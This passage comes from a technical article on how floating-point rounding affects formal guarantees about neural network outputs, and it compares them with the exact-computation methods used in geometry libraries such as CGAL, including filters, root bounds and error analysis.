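# Formal guarantees for neural network inference and their numerical robustness

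## What a guarantee about a network's output refers to

Neural network inference is the computation a trained network uses to turn an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a label for the object in the image. A formal guarantee about inference is a mathematical proof that the output has a stated property, either for one input or for every input in a range. Engineers want such proofs for uses like aircraft collision avoidance, where testing examples leaves too many situations unchecked. Neural network verification is the research field that tries to supply these proofs.

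Any proof about a neural network's output has to account for rounding in computer arithmetic. The Computational Geometry Algorithms Library (CGAL) handles rounding very well. It constructs objects such as the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them, and CGAL's *The Exact Computation Paradigm* promises correct results despite rounding in intermediate steps. Can a neural network come with the same promise?

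Guarantees about a network's output are hard to interpret partly because "correct" is ambiguous. A geometry library's convex hull is correct if it matches the mathematical definition, but a network's output could be judged against what its users wanted, what its weights define in exact arithmetic, or what the program computes on the machine. These can differ even for a network with two inputs and a handful of additions.

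### From input to margin

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and then applies a simple function, the activation, to every component. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, writes layer ℓ as

a_ℓ = W_ℓ z_(ℓ−1) + b_ℓ,  z_ℓ = φ_ℓ(a_ℓ),

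where z_0 is the input, W_ℓ the weight matrix, b_ℓ the bias vector and φ_ℓ the activation. The usual activation in verification work is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(a) = max(0, a). Without some activation of this kind the whole chain would collapse into a single matrix product plus a constant.

Nearly all of the arithmetic is in the matrix products. Each component of W z is a dot product, the sum of the entries in one row of W multiplied by the matching entries of z. One of Murray's networks, which classifies CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, takes 3,072 numbers as input and has 512 neurons in its first layer. That layer alone needs 512 dot products of 3,072 terms each.

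The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each class, called a logit. The predicted class is the argmax, the class with the largest logit. The margin is the predicted class's logit minus a competing class's logit, and the prediction does not change as long as its margin over every competitor stays positive. If two logits tie for largest, argmax needs a convention, such as taking the class that comes first in the list.

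A network small enough to follow by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, and computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2),  h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),  m = h1 − h2.

Let h1 be the logit of class A and h2 the logit of class B, so that m is the margin of A over B. At the input (1, 0.5), h1 is 1.5 and h2 is 0.5, so the margin is 1.0 and the network predicts A. When x1 > |x2|, both ReLUs pass their arguments through unchanged, so m = 2·x2. When x1 < −|x2|, both arguments are negative, so both ReLUs return zero and m = 0.

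### What rounding does to a sum

Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic. A floating-point number is a signed whole number with a fixed number of binary digits, called the significand, multiplied by a power of two. Between one power of two and the next, the available numbers are evenly spaced, and the spacing doubles at each power. When the exact result of an operation falls between two available numbers, the machine rounds it, normally to the nearer one or, if they are equally near, to the one whose last binary digit is 0.

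The standard error model describes the computed result of one operation as the exact result times (1 + δ), where the size of δ is at most u, the unit roundoff. With p binary digits in the significand, u is 2^-p. The model assumes that no result overflows, that is, exceeds the largest number in the format. Multiplication needs a tiny additional error term when the result is extremely close to zero.

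Each operation on its own is therefore very accurate, but the result of a sum can depend on how its terms are grouped, which does not happen with real numbers. Just above 2^53, float64 numbers are 2 apart, so 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. Computed from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this pair to show that floating-point addition is not associative. In their second example, only the format changes, and 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in float32 but 1 in float64.

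How far can a whole dot product drift? Take one with n terms. Each term goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, so it picks up at most n factors of the form (1 + δ). Together these change it by a relative amount of at most

γ_n = (1 + u)^n − 1.

Apart from the tiny extra term near zero, the computed dot product then differs from the true one by at most γ_n times the sum of the absolute values of the terms. This bound holds for every order of summation because no term goes through more than n − 1 additions. When positive and negative terms cancel, the sum of absolute values can be far larger than the result, so the bound can be large relative to the result.

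While n·u is small, γ_n is close to n·u. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image the three common formats compare as follows.

| Format | Binary digits in the significand | u | n·u for n = 3072 | γ_n for n = 3072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 2^-53 | 3.4 × 10^-13 | 3.4 × 10^-13 |
| float32 | 24 | 2^-24 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 |
| float16 | 11 | 2^-11 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

In float32, the worst-case error is about 0.02% of the sum of the absolute values. In float16, the bound permits an error 3.5 times as large as that sum. The true dot product can never exceed the sum in magnitude, so the float16 bound does not establish whether the dot product is positive. Murray's certifier, a program that proves predictions stable under small input changes, rejects any model with a layer where n·u reaches 1, so it rejects the CIFAR-10 network at float16.

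The figure of 1.5 means that this method cannot give a useful proof for float16 networks, but they may still produce usable outputs. The bound assumes that every rounding error pushes the same way, and as Murray notes, worst-case bounds of this sort can far exceed the deviation that a network incurs in practice. Some accelerators also add up float16 products in float32, which makes the errors much smaller.

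### Three objects that share a name

People say "the network" for all three of the candidates above, so it helps to pull them apart.

A specification defines mathematically which outputs are correct for which inputs. It usually captures only part of the intended behaviour, which is what people want the network to do. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, consists of networks that take five measurements of two aircraft's relative position and motion and return one of five steering advisories. One of its specifications is precise but covers only a small part of flying safely. It requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

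Correct behavior is harder to specify for images, because there is no formula for "contains a pedestrian". Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that in most cases nobody can mathematically define the set of inputs a network will meet in use. Verification work therefore often checks robustness instead, the property that every input within a stated distance of a given input receives the same class. This property doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, so a network that misses the pedestrian in every nearby version of a photograph still counts as robust there.

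Even a clear intention can lose some of its meaning when it is expressed in numbers, a problem Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. In their example, a network receives a yes-or-no input as 0.0 for "yes" and 1.0 for "no". Verifiers commonly let such an input take any value from 0 to 1, because treating each permitted value as a separate case takes a lot of computation. A proof then has to cover values like 0.005 that correspond to neither answer.

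The real-arithmetic network is the function that the stored weights define when every operation is exact. This function is well defined because each stored weight is a specific number. Szász and colleagues call it the theoretical model.

The deployed network is the program that runs, including its number format, order of operations, software libraries and hardware. Szász and colleagues write it as r(x; θ, E), where θ is the weights and E is every detail of the environment that can affect the result. The deployed network accepts only inputs that its number format can represent. In some environments the order of additions varies from run to run, so they let r be the set of all outputs with a non-zero chance of occurring.

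All three differ in the two-input network. Suppose its users want class A to score strictly higher than class B whenever x2 is positive.

| Input (x1, x2) | Intended margin | Real-arithmetic margin | Margin in float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | positive | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (−1, 0.5) | positive | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2^-25) | positive | 2^-24 | 0 |

At (−1, 0.5) both ReLUs return zero and the classes tie. Every number in that calculation is exact in float32, so the deployed program gives the same result as the real-arithmetic network. That result is wrong because of the weights, so more precision would not correct it.

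The input (1, 2^-25) fails because of rounding rather than the weights. In real arithmetic, the margin is 2·x2, or 2^-24, which is small but positive, as the users wanted. In float32, however, 1 + 2^-25 rounds to 1. The other sum, 1 − 2^-25, lies exactly halfway between 1 and the next float32 number below it, and the tie-breaking rule rounds it to 1 as well. Both logits are therefore 1, and the margin is zero.

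### Sound and complete with respect to what

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one. Either is easy to achieve alone. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless, and one that always returns "true" is complete but also certifies every false property.

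Real tools can also be sound or complete without being both. Szász and colleagues observe that an ordinary search for a counterexample, run on the deployed program itself, becomes a complete verifier if it answers "true" whenever it finds nothing, because it will then answer "true" whenever no counterexample exists. This verifier is not sound, because the search can miss a counterexample.

Both definitions depend on the phrase "true property", and whether a property is true depends on the object it describes. Consider the claim that A scores strictly higher than B whenever x1 is 1 and x2 lies between 2^-25 and 1. The claim holds for the real-arithmetic network but fails for the float32 program when x2 is 2^-25. A verifier that certifies the claim is therefore correct only about the real-arithmetic network, even if its own calculations contain no errors.

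The deployed program can also satisfy a property that the real-arithmetic network violates, such as the requirement that B not score strictly higher than A. At (1, −2^-25), the real-arithmetic margin is −2^-24, so B wins, but float32 again produces a tie. A proof about either one therefore does not by itself establish the property for the other. Transferring a guarantee requires a bound on the difference between their outputs, and γ_n is the usual starting point for deriving one.

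According to Murray, most verifiers are proved sound only for the real-arithmetic network. He lists a few exceptions, including tools whose bounds account for the network's own rounding. Szász and colleagues do not accept that such tools are sound for deployed networks in general, because the bounds can fail when the verifier does not know the order of operations. Much of this disagreement is about how much of the computing environment a guarantee has to specify. Murray's own guarantee covers any order of summation within a dot product, provided that the machine rounds each operation separately and to nearest. It does not cover fused operations, in which the hardware combines several steps before rounding.

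The field's standards have started to let users specify which object a guarantee refers to. The first version of VNN-LIB, the common language for writing queries to verifiers, had no way to state a number type. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026) lets users declare inputs and outputs as, for example, float32 or "real". By choosing "real", the user explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a real-valued function and accepts that the answer may be wrong about the running program.

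Specifying "float32" does not fully determine what a network computes. The networks come as files in ONNX, a widely used exchange format that has no formal semantics and, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, does not fix the order of operations. To address this, Roy and colleagues leave a place in the standard for a mathematical account of what an ONNX file computes. A working group formed in 2024 to write such an account for part of ONNX, but it has not announced a release date.

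The organisers of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, have to settle this question in practice, because tools must submit any counterexample they claim to have found for checking. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports cases in which the same counterexample gave different outputs on different hardware. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance in these checks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that loosening the constraints in this way changes the problem, so one tool can correctly prove a property while another correctly refutes the loosened version.

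The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run that input through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed to have proved the property loses 150 points. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 10^-4 is allowed, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool is penalised.

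Under these rules, if the reference program adds in float32 as described above, (1, 2^-25) is a valid counterexample to the claim about the two-input network for x2 between 2^-25 and 1. A tool that had correctly proved the claim in real arithmetic would be penalized. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that many verifiers implicitly assume real arithmetic. They call the rule a compromise. Fixing the software and platform makes a borderline verdict reproducible, but the verdict still depends on that implementation.

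## How geometry libraries compute exact answers

A convex hull program reads coordinates and returns a list of corners. Rounding can ruin that list by way of the program's predicates, the sign questions on which it branches. Many geometric algorithms depend on the orientation predicate. Given three points p, q and r in the plane, it determines whether r lies to the left of the line from p to q, to the right of it, or on it. The program first subtracts p from the other two points, which gives the vectors f = q − p and g = r − p, and then computes

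orient(p, q, r) = sign(f_x·g_y − f_y·g_x).

The expression in parentheses is a 2×2 determinant. A positive sign means left, a negative sign means right, and zero means the three points are collinear.

### How one wrong sign breaks a convex hull

A simple hull algorithm starts with a triangle whose corners run counter-clockwise, then takes the remaining points one at a time. A point to the right of some edge is outside the current hull, so the program adds it as a corner and removes any corners that the new one makes redundant. The program discards all other points.

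Kettner, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2006), in *Classroom Examples of Robustness Problems in Geometric Computations*, ran this algorithm in float64 on nine points, of which the first four are:

| Coordinate | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7.3000000000000194 | 24.000000000000068 | 24.00000000000005 | 0.50000000000001621 |
| y | 7.3000000000000167 | 24.000000000000071 | 24.000000000000053 | 0.50000000000001243 |

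All four points lie almost on the line y = x. The first three form an extremely thin triangle, and p4 is outside it, more than nine units beyond the nearest corner. In exact arithmetic, the determinant for p3, p1 and p4 is about −2.4 × 10^-14, which puts p4 to the right of the edge from p3 to p1. Float64 arithmetic gives +5.7 × 10^-14, which puts it to the left. Since p4 is also to the left of the other two edges, the program finds no edge with p4 on its right and discards the point. It handles the remaining five points correctly, but the finished hull is missing its lower-left corner.

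The subtractions introduce the rounding error that makes the sign wrong. Float64 numbers near 0.5 are 2^-53 apart, while those between 16 and 32 are 2^-48 apart, so subtracting a large coordinate from a small one can lose the last few binary digits of the small one. Both factors in each product are negative here, so the table lists their absolute values.

| Difference | Exact size | Size in float64 |
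|---|---|---|
| x of p1 minus x of p3 | 16.70000000000003038 | 16.70000000000003126 |
| y of p4 minus y of p3 | 23.50000000000004086 | 23.50000000000004263 |
| y of p1 minus y of p3 | 16.70000000000003659 | 16.70000000000003837 |
| x of p4 minus x of p3 | 23.50000000000003353 | 23.50000000000003197 |

Even if all the arithmetic after the subtractions were exact, the rounded differences would give a determinant of +1.1 × 10^-14. The two products, both close to 392.45, then round to neighbouring float64 numbers, and the program returns the gap between them, 5.7 × 10^-14, as the determinant.

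When all coordinates are within a factor of two of each other, the subtractions are exact. Rounding can then turn a nonzero determinant into zero but can't reverse its sign, because rounding two products never swaps their order. Kettner and colleagues therefore chose coordinates from a wider range.

They also produced a failure in which a point appears to lie to the right of all three edges of a triangle, which is geometrically impossible. A program searching for an edge that does not have the point on its right then never stops. In another failure, the predicate's result depends on the order in which the program passes it the same three points. A different hull algorithm then skips its starting point and loops forever.

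Programmers often treat any determinant smaller than some tolerance as zero. With a tolerance of 10^-10, Kettner and colleagues found that the band of points classified as collinear became wider but its boundary stayed just as ragged. The tolerance also doesn't correct the error at p4, since a point classified as collinear with an edge still isn't classified as outside it.

### Why correct decisions are enough

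The alternative is to make every decision correctly. Yap and Dubé (1994) described a style of numerical computing based on exact computation. *Robust Geometric Computation* (Yap, 1997) calls the geometric version exact geometric computation. Its decisions must be exact, but the numbers behind them can be approximate as long as each sign is correct.

That suffices because a program whose predicates are all correct takes the same branches as an ideal program running the same algorithm in exact arithmetic. If the first predicate is correct, both programs go on to evaluate the same second predicate on the same points, and so on until they return the same list of corners. A determinant of −2.4 × 10^-14 and a crude estimate of −10^-14 lead to the same hull because both are negative.

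Some researchers tried requiring only that a program's decisions be consistent with one another, which would make them correct for some slightly perturbed input. But checking whether a new answer follows from all the earlier ones amounts to theorem proving, as *Recent Progress in Exact Geometric Computation* (Li, Pion and Yap, 2004) explains. Determining each sign correctly for the actual input often takes less computation, and it also makes the decisions consistent.

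Doing all the arithmetic exactly would also work, but it can be very slow. Li and colleagues cite an early experiment in which straightforward rational arithmetic made a triangulation program about 10,000 times slower than its floating-point version. Interval filters cut that slowdown by a factor of about a thousand.

### From a rounded value to a certain sign

A floating-point filter starts with the ordinary float64 calculation and computes a bound on its error. If the result is further from zero than the bound, its sign must be correct, and the predicate is finished. For the orientation test, Shewchuk (1996), in *Robust Adaptive Floating-Point Geometric Predicates*, uses the bound

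(3u + 16u²)(|w1| + |w2|),

where w1 and w2 are the two computed products and u is 2^-53. For p3, p1 and p4 the bound is 2.6 × 10^-13. The computed determinant is only 5.7 × 10^-14, so its sign is in doubt and the filter correctly refuses to answer. It takes very little to get out of this zone. Raise p4 by 10^-12 and the determinant becomes about −1.7 × 10^-11, more than sixty times the bound.

Filters differ in when they compute their bounds. A static filter computes most of its bound before the program runs, using the largest inputs the program will accept, so it is fast but its bound is loose. A dynamic filter uses the actual values, which takes longer per test but means it falls back on slower methods less often.

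Interval arithmetic is a common way to build a dynamic filter. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper endpoint, and rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, so the true value stays between them. If the final interval excludes zero, the sign is certain. In the example, the interval runs from −2.3 × 10^-13 to +1.7 × 10^-13, so the sign is still undetermined.

Switching a processor between rounding down and rounding up is slow, so implementations compute a + b rounded down as −((−a) − b) with the subtraction rounded up. Each predicate then needs only one switch at the start and one at the end. According to Li and colleagues, most experiments find that interval arithmetic makes whole algorithms three to four times slower than plain floating point. But it rarely leaves a predicate undecided, and CGAL can apply it to a predicate without analysing its formula.

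Shewchuk's method continues from where the simple filter gives up. It represents a number as an expansion, a sum of ordinary floating-point numbers whose binary digits do not overlap. The number 2^300 + 2^-300 takes two such terms, whereas a conventional high-precision format needs at least 601 bits. Expansions are practical because a few extra operations recover the exact rounding error of an addition. For |a| ≥ |b|, the program computes

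s = a + b,  t = s − a,  e = b − t,

rounding each step to nearest, and then s + e equals the true sum exactly. With a = 2^53 and b = 1, the first addition loses the 1, but e gets it back.

The orientation test has up to four stages, A to D. Stage A is the filter above. Stage B keeps the rounded differences but multiplies and subtracts them exactly, which gives +1.1 × 10^-14 for the example, still the wrong sign. The program doesn't accept this result because it also checks whether the four subtractions had rounding errors, and here all four did. Stage C adds an approximate correction for those errors, about −3.5 × 10^-14, which gives −2.4 × 10^-14. Its error bound is proportional to u² and far smaller than the result's magnitude, so the predicate returns a negative sign and p4 stays in the hull. Stage D computes the whole determinant exactly and runs only if stage C fails.

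Shewchuk tested his predicates in programs for Delaunay triangulation, which joins points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. On a million random points, all 9.5 million orientation tests ended at stage A, and the complete program, which also tests points against circles, took 61.7 seconds instead of 57.3. On a million points in a tilted grid, chosen to be difficult, only three orientation tests needed stage D.

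The three-dimensional version joins points into tetrahedra, and its running time depended much more on the data. For 10,000 points close to the surface of a sphere, the running time rose from 3 seconds to 34. For a tilted grid, the robust program took 108.5 seconds, while the ordinary one never finished because rounding sent it into an infinite loop.

When a filter fails in other systems, the usual fallback is exact rational arithmetic. Every finite float64 number is a whole number times a power of two, so software that supports integers of any length can add, subtract and multiply these inputs without error and store quotients as fractions. This lets a library distinguish cases that the hardware can't. CGAL guarantees that a line which misses a point by 10^-380, a distance smaller than any positive float64 number, will also miss it in the program.

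### Constructions and lazy evaluation

So far every predicate has worked on the original points. Many algorithms also create new points, such as the midpoint of a segment or the crossing of two lines. In *Robustness Issues*, Devillers and Schirra distinguish predicates, whose results contain no numerical data, from constructions, which may compute new numbers. Picking one of two existing points is a special case, which they call a selection, that introduces no new numbers. A convex hull needs only predicates and selections, because all its corners are input points.

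A rounded construction can make later predicates give wrong results even if each one is evaluated exactly, because they test the wrong point. This is why, for example, CGAL's distance functions return the squared distance. A square root is usually irrational, and an approximate distance might become the input to another algorithm.

Exact constructions tend to produce long numbers. If lines have equations with L-bit coefficients, their crossing points need about 2L bits per coordinate, and points constructed from those crossings need more. Lazy evaluation delays computing these numbers exactly. Benouamer, Jaillon and colleagues present an exact arithmetic library that does this, LEA, in *A "Lazy" Solution to Imprecision in Computational Geometry*. LEA first stores a new number as an interval plus the expression that defines it. The interval is enough to decide most comparisons, and the library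 evaluates the expression exactly only when the interval is too wide to decide one.

Some number types can also raise the precision step by step. To compute a sum with an error of at most 2^-p, they compute each of its two terms with an error of at most 2^-(p+2). Those errors add up to at most 2^-(p+1), so rounding the sum can add up to another 2^-(p+1). The process repeats for each term, down to the input numbers. LEDA, the Library of Efficient Data Types and Algorithms, has a number type that works this way, and CGAL can use it for problems that involve roots.

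A user may later want short coordinates again, perhaps to feed one program's output into another. Rounding each point separately can make segments cross that did not cross before. Snap rounding, a more careful method for line segments, covers the plane with a grid of square cells and marks every cell that contains an endpoint or a crossing. It then bends each segment that passes through a marked cell so that it goes through the cell's centre. The segments become slightly crooked, all their vertices lie on the grid, and vertices in the same cell merge.

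Merging changes the structure, but forbidding all such changes can make rounding intractable. Yap cites a proof that rounding a collection of disjoint polygons while preserving their structure is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Li and colleagues prefer to compute the exact object first and then round it separately. The guarantee then covers the unrounded object, but the next program takes the rounded one as its exact input.

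### Deciding whether a number is zero

Intervals can prove that a number is positive or negative, but they may never prove that it is exactly zero, because more precision narrows the interval but still leaves zero inside it. For rational expressions, computing the exact value settles the question. Square roots are harder because their decimal expansions usually go on forever. Mehlhorn, one of Kettner's co-authors, wrote a floating-point program to compare two distances with nested square roots and reported that he "found a few examples where the program worked."

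Geometry libraries determine the sign of an expression using a root bound, also called a zero bound or separation bound. This is a positive number b, computed from the expression, such that the expression's value is either zero or at least b in absolute value. The program approximates the value with an error smaller than b/2. If the approximation is smaller than b/2 in absolute value, the true value must be zero. Otherwise the approximation has the correct sign.

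The orientation test has a simple bound of this kind. All the coordinates in the hull example are whole multiples of 2^-53, so their determinant is a whole multiple of 2^-106 and cannot lie strictly between zero and that number. Expressions with roots need more theory. Take

√2 + √(5 − 2√6) − √3.

This is exactly zero because 5 − 2√6 is the square of √3 − √2. One bound that Li and colleagues describe, for expressions made of whole numbers and roots without division, has the form

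b = U^-(D−1).

U is the value of the expression with every minus sign changed to a plus, which is about 6.29 here. D is the product of the degrees of all the roots, so four square roots give 2^4 = 16. This makes b equal to 6.29^-15, or about 10^-12, so roughly 12 decimal digits are enough to prove that the expression is zero. Another bound, based on the eigenvalues of matrices, requires 39 digits for the same expression.

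Better bounds save a great deal of time. Li and colleagues timed a zero test for an expression with two square roots that occurs in a standard algorithm for Voronoi diagrams, which divide the plane according to the nearest input object. At their largest input size, the test took 3.9 seconds with one bound and about 80 seconds with either of two others. Programmers can trigger such slow tests by accident. In one program, a loop went through the corners of a polygon and stopped when the current corner equalled the first. The corners were constructed points, and comparing them nearly halted the computation.

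The method requires a root bound. Such bounds exist for algebraic numbers, the roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, which cover most of computational geometry. For expressions that also contain exponentials and logarithms, Yap reports that nobody knows whether an algorithm can always decide if the value is zero. An algorithm can do this if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

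### Degenerate inputs

A determinant of zero is often the correct answer. Three points on a line or four points on a circle are called degenerate inputs, and designers put them into drawings on purpose because walls and machine parts have straight edges. Exact predicates detect these cases reliably, but Sacks points out that the algorithm must still handle them. For instance, a hull program needs a rule for points in the middle of an edge.

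Sometimes a mathematical definition allows more than one answer. The four corners of a square lie on one circle, so either diagonal produces a valid Delaunay triangulation. Teillaud's *Robustness* shows that a program may count a new point on the circle as inside or outside, but mixing the two choices leads to inconsistency. Symbolic perturbation is one way to keep the choices consistent. It treats each point as if a fixed rule had moved it by an infinitely small amount, so ties always break the same way.

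Degenerate inputs also make filters much less useful. On random 3×3 determinants with 32-bit entries, exact evaluation took about 66 times as long as plain floating point, and one filter that Li and colleagues discuss cut this to about 3 times. On determinants that were exactly zero, evaluation took about 56 times as long as floating point with or without the filter, because every test had to fall back on exact arithmetic.

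Rounding can remove a degeneracy before the library receives the input. Three points that are collinear in a drawing may no longer be collinear once their decimal coordinates are rounded to float64. An exact predicate will then return a left or right turn, which is correct for the stored points but not for the original drawing.

### What the guarantee costs and requires

According to CGAL, exact computation has an overhead of around 25% in the best case, such as three-dimensional Delaunay triangulation, compared with algorithms that use only fixed-precision numbers. The overhead can reach 80% for arrangements of line segments, where the program has to construct the crossings, and can go "well beyond that" in other applications. The guarantee that exact computation provides holds only under certain conditions, and the library can't check all of them by itself.

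Geometry libraries have to treat their inputs as exact. If surveyed coordinates are wrong by a centimetre, CGAL still returns the exact convex hull of the recorded points. Yap considers this acceptable for a plain set of points, which has no further constraints that measurement error could violate. Otherwise the user has to clean up the data or restate the problem, for example by asking for the convex hull of small balls around the measured positions. Restating the problem usually makes it harder to solve, and it is less obvious how to do so for an input such as a photograph given to a neural network.

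The problem must also have a defined answer, as computing a convex hull does. When several answers are valid, as with the square, the specification has to allow all of them or include a rule for choosing one.

The program must be able to determine the sign of every predicate. Rational arithmetic and root bounds make this possible for algebraic problems. The fast stages also depend on other assumptions, including that the hardware rounds as the IEEE 754 floating-point standard prescribes and that numbers stay within the format's range.

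Finally, exact predicates can't repair a wrong algorithm, so someone has to prove that the algorithm is correct when its predicates are. For the hull program, the proof uses the fact that a point is outside a convex polygon exactly when it lies to the right of some edge. Float64 broke that rule for p4, and exact predicates restore it. Devillers and Schirra note that in a large library like CGAL, the correctness of some components depends on that of the components they use.

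## Evaluating a neural network exactly on one input

Like a convex hull program, a classifier depends on correct predicates, which it evaluates in its last step. Choosing between classes A and B requires the sign of the margin between their logits, and finding the largest of ten logits takes nine such comparisons. If every comparison has the correct sign, argmax returns the class that the network would assign in real arithmetic.

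A ReLU network also has a predicate in every hidden neuron, because max(0, a) branches on the sign of a. A wrong branch here does much less harm than in a hull program, where one wrong sign discarded a point more than nine units outside the triangle. If rounding changes a from −10^-9 to +10^-9, the ReLU returns 10^-9 instead of 0. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so a wrong branch adds no error beyond what rounding already caused. A program can therefore leave some ReLU signs undecided and still find the exact class, as long as it gets the signs of the final margins right.

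### How long the exact numbers get

Floating-point weights and inputs are rational numbers, so software can add and multiply them without error, as geometry libraries do with coordinates. ReLU either keeps a number or replaces it with zero, so the logits are rational too, and a program can always distinguish a zero margin between them from a tiny one.

Take a network with ten layers, 512 inputs to each layer, and 8-bit whole numbers as its inputs and weights. Multiplying by a weight lengthens a number by at most 8 bits. Adding 512 products, which is 2^9 of them, lengthens it by at most 9 more. After ten layers the longest number has at most about

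8 + 10·(8 + 9) = 178 bits,

which fits in three 64-bit machine words. The ten weight matrices hold about 2.6 million weights, so the whole evaluation takes roughly eight million word multiplications, a small job for a laptop. Many deployed 8-bit networks round each layer's results back to 8 bits, and in that case the rounding is part of the function to evaluate.

The numbers stay short because one factor in every product is a stored weight, so each layer adds only a fixed number of bits. In geometric computations, by contrast, each round of constructing intersection points multiplies the length of the numbers.

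Float32 weights have different exponents, so exact addition has to line up numbers of very different sizes. A weight of size 2^-20 can have a last binary digit worth 2^-43. If all non-zero weights are between 2^-20 and 1 in size, each is a whole multiple of 2^-43 and takes 43 bits. Over the full range of float32, from multiples of 2^-149 to just under 2^128, a weight can take 277 bits.

| Weights, with 8-bit inputs | Bits per weight | Longest number after ten layers |
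|---|---|---|
| 8-bit whole numbers | 8 | 178 bits |
| float32, sizes from 2^-20 to 1 | 43 | 528 bits |
| any finite float32 | 277 | 2,868 bits |

These counts also give a root bound. In the middle row, every logit is an integer multiple of 2^-430, so any nonzero margin is at least that large.

### A filter for a network

Most margins are nowhere near zero, so exact arithmetic on every input would waste time. A floating-point filter for a network runs it in ordinary floating point and keeps two numbers for each neuron: the computed value ẑ and a bound e on its distance from the exact value. The inputs are exact, so their e is 0. From one layer to the next, the bounds follow

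e_new = |W|·(e + γ_n·|ẑ|),

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value, and n is the number of terms in each dot product, counting the bias as one term. The e inside the parentheses carries earlier errors forward, and γ_n·|ẑ| covers the rounding in the new dot products. ReLU leaves the bound valid. It can even improve it: if a computed value is negative and further from zero than its bound, the exact value is negative too, and the neuron's output is 0 with no error at all.

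At the end, the program certifies class A if ẑ_A − e_A is larger than ẑ_B + e_B for every competing class B. Computing the bounds takes one extra matrix product per layer, so the filter requires about twice as much computation as plain evaluation. For a strict guarantee, the program must also round the bounds upwards and include the tiny error term for results near zero. If the test fails, the program repeats the calculation in higher precision, where γ_n is smaller, and uses exact arithmetic only if that also fails.

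For the two-input network at (1, 2^-25), float32 gives two logits of 1, each with an error bound of about 2^-23, so the filter can't certify either class. In float64, the computed margin is 2^-24 and the bounds shrink to about 2^-52, small enough to certify A. At (1, 0), the margin is exactly zero, so it can't exceed the error bound at any precision, but exact arithmetic finds the tie immediately.

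The bound can grow very fast with depth. Suppose the ten-layer network has random weights with mean zero and standard deviation 1/16, a usual starting point for training at this width, and that half of the neurons in each layer are active. The absolute values of 256 such weights add up to about 13, so each layer multiplies the bound by about 13. For inputs of size 1, the final bound is in the millions in float32 and about 0.01 in float64. The logits are around 1, so a float32 filter would never certify anything here, while a float64 filter usually would.

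*A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020) describes a tool that translates models from Keras, a machine-learning library, into C++ and bounds their floating-point errors. The tool uses interval arithmetic and affine arithmetic, which tracks the errors that several numbers share so that these errors can cancel.

### How large the errors are in practice

Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, studied how far worst-case bounds like the filter's exceed the errors that occur in practice. They use backward error, which measures how much the weights would have to change for exact arithmetic to give the output that the machine computed. In the worst case, each weight in a layer changes by a relative amount of at most about

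(n + ℓ/κ)·u.

Here n is the number of inputs to the layer, and ℓ·u bounds the relative error in computing the activation function. The activation's condition number, κ, is the relative change in its output per unit of relative change in its input. Multiplying the backward error by the condition number of the whole network gives an estimate of the output error.

If the rounding errors behave like random numbers that average zero regardless of earlier errors, the factor n in the bound can be replaced by λ√n, where a larger λ makes the bound more likely to hold. Stochastic rounding satisfies this assumption because it rounds up or down at random so that the average error is zero. Most deployed programs round to nearest, which is deterministic, so for them the assumption is only a model. If the weights also average zero, as they roughly do in many trained networks, a constant of about 2.5 replaces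 n. For a layer with 784 inputs and λ = 1, the three factors are 784, 28 and about 2.5.

Beuzeville and colleagues compared these bounds with measured errors on networks that classify Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They ran the networks in float32, treated float64 results as exact, and used ten test images at each stage of training. The √n bound tracked the errors but was still rather pessimistic, and the bound for mean-zero weights was much closer. A convolutional network, which applies small patterns of weights across the whole image, had about a tenth of the backward error of a fully connected one. The two networks' output errors were of the same order, so the convolutional network was about ten times more sensitive to small changes. The team measured errors in the output vector before argmax, so the experiment doesn't show how often rounding changes the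 predicted class.

A filter that requires certainty can't use the probabilistic bounds, which hold only with probability at least 1 − 2N·exp(−λ²/2), where N is the number of weights. The experiments used λ = 1, which makes this expression negative, so the plotted curves show the typical size of the errors but aren't guaranteed bounds. For the fully connected network, which has 897,000 weights, a 99% guarantee requires λ of about 6.2. This raises the factor for 784 inputs from 28 to about 174, which is still four and a half times smaller than in the worst case.

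### Recomputing only the sensitive dot products

Rounding affects some neurons much more than others. El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, show that the relative error in a neuron's output is proportional to the product of two condition numbers. One belongs to the activation function. For ReLU it is 1 when the dot product is positive and 0 when it is negative, because a slightly wrong negative number still becomes exactly zero. The other belongs to the dot product and equals

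(sum of the absolute values of the terms) / |sum of the terms|.

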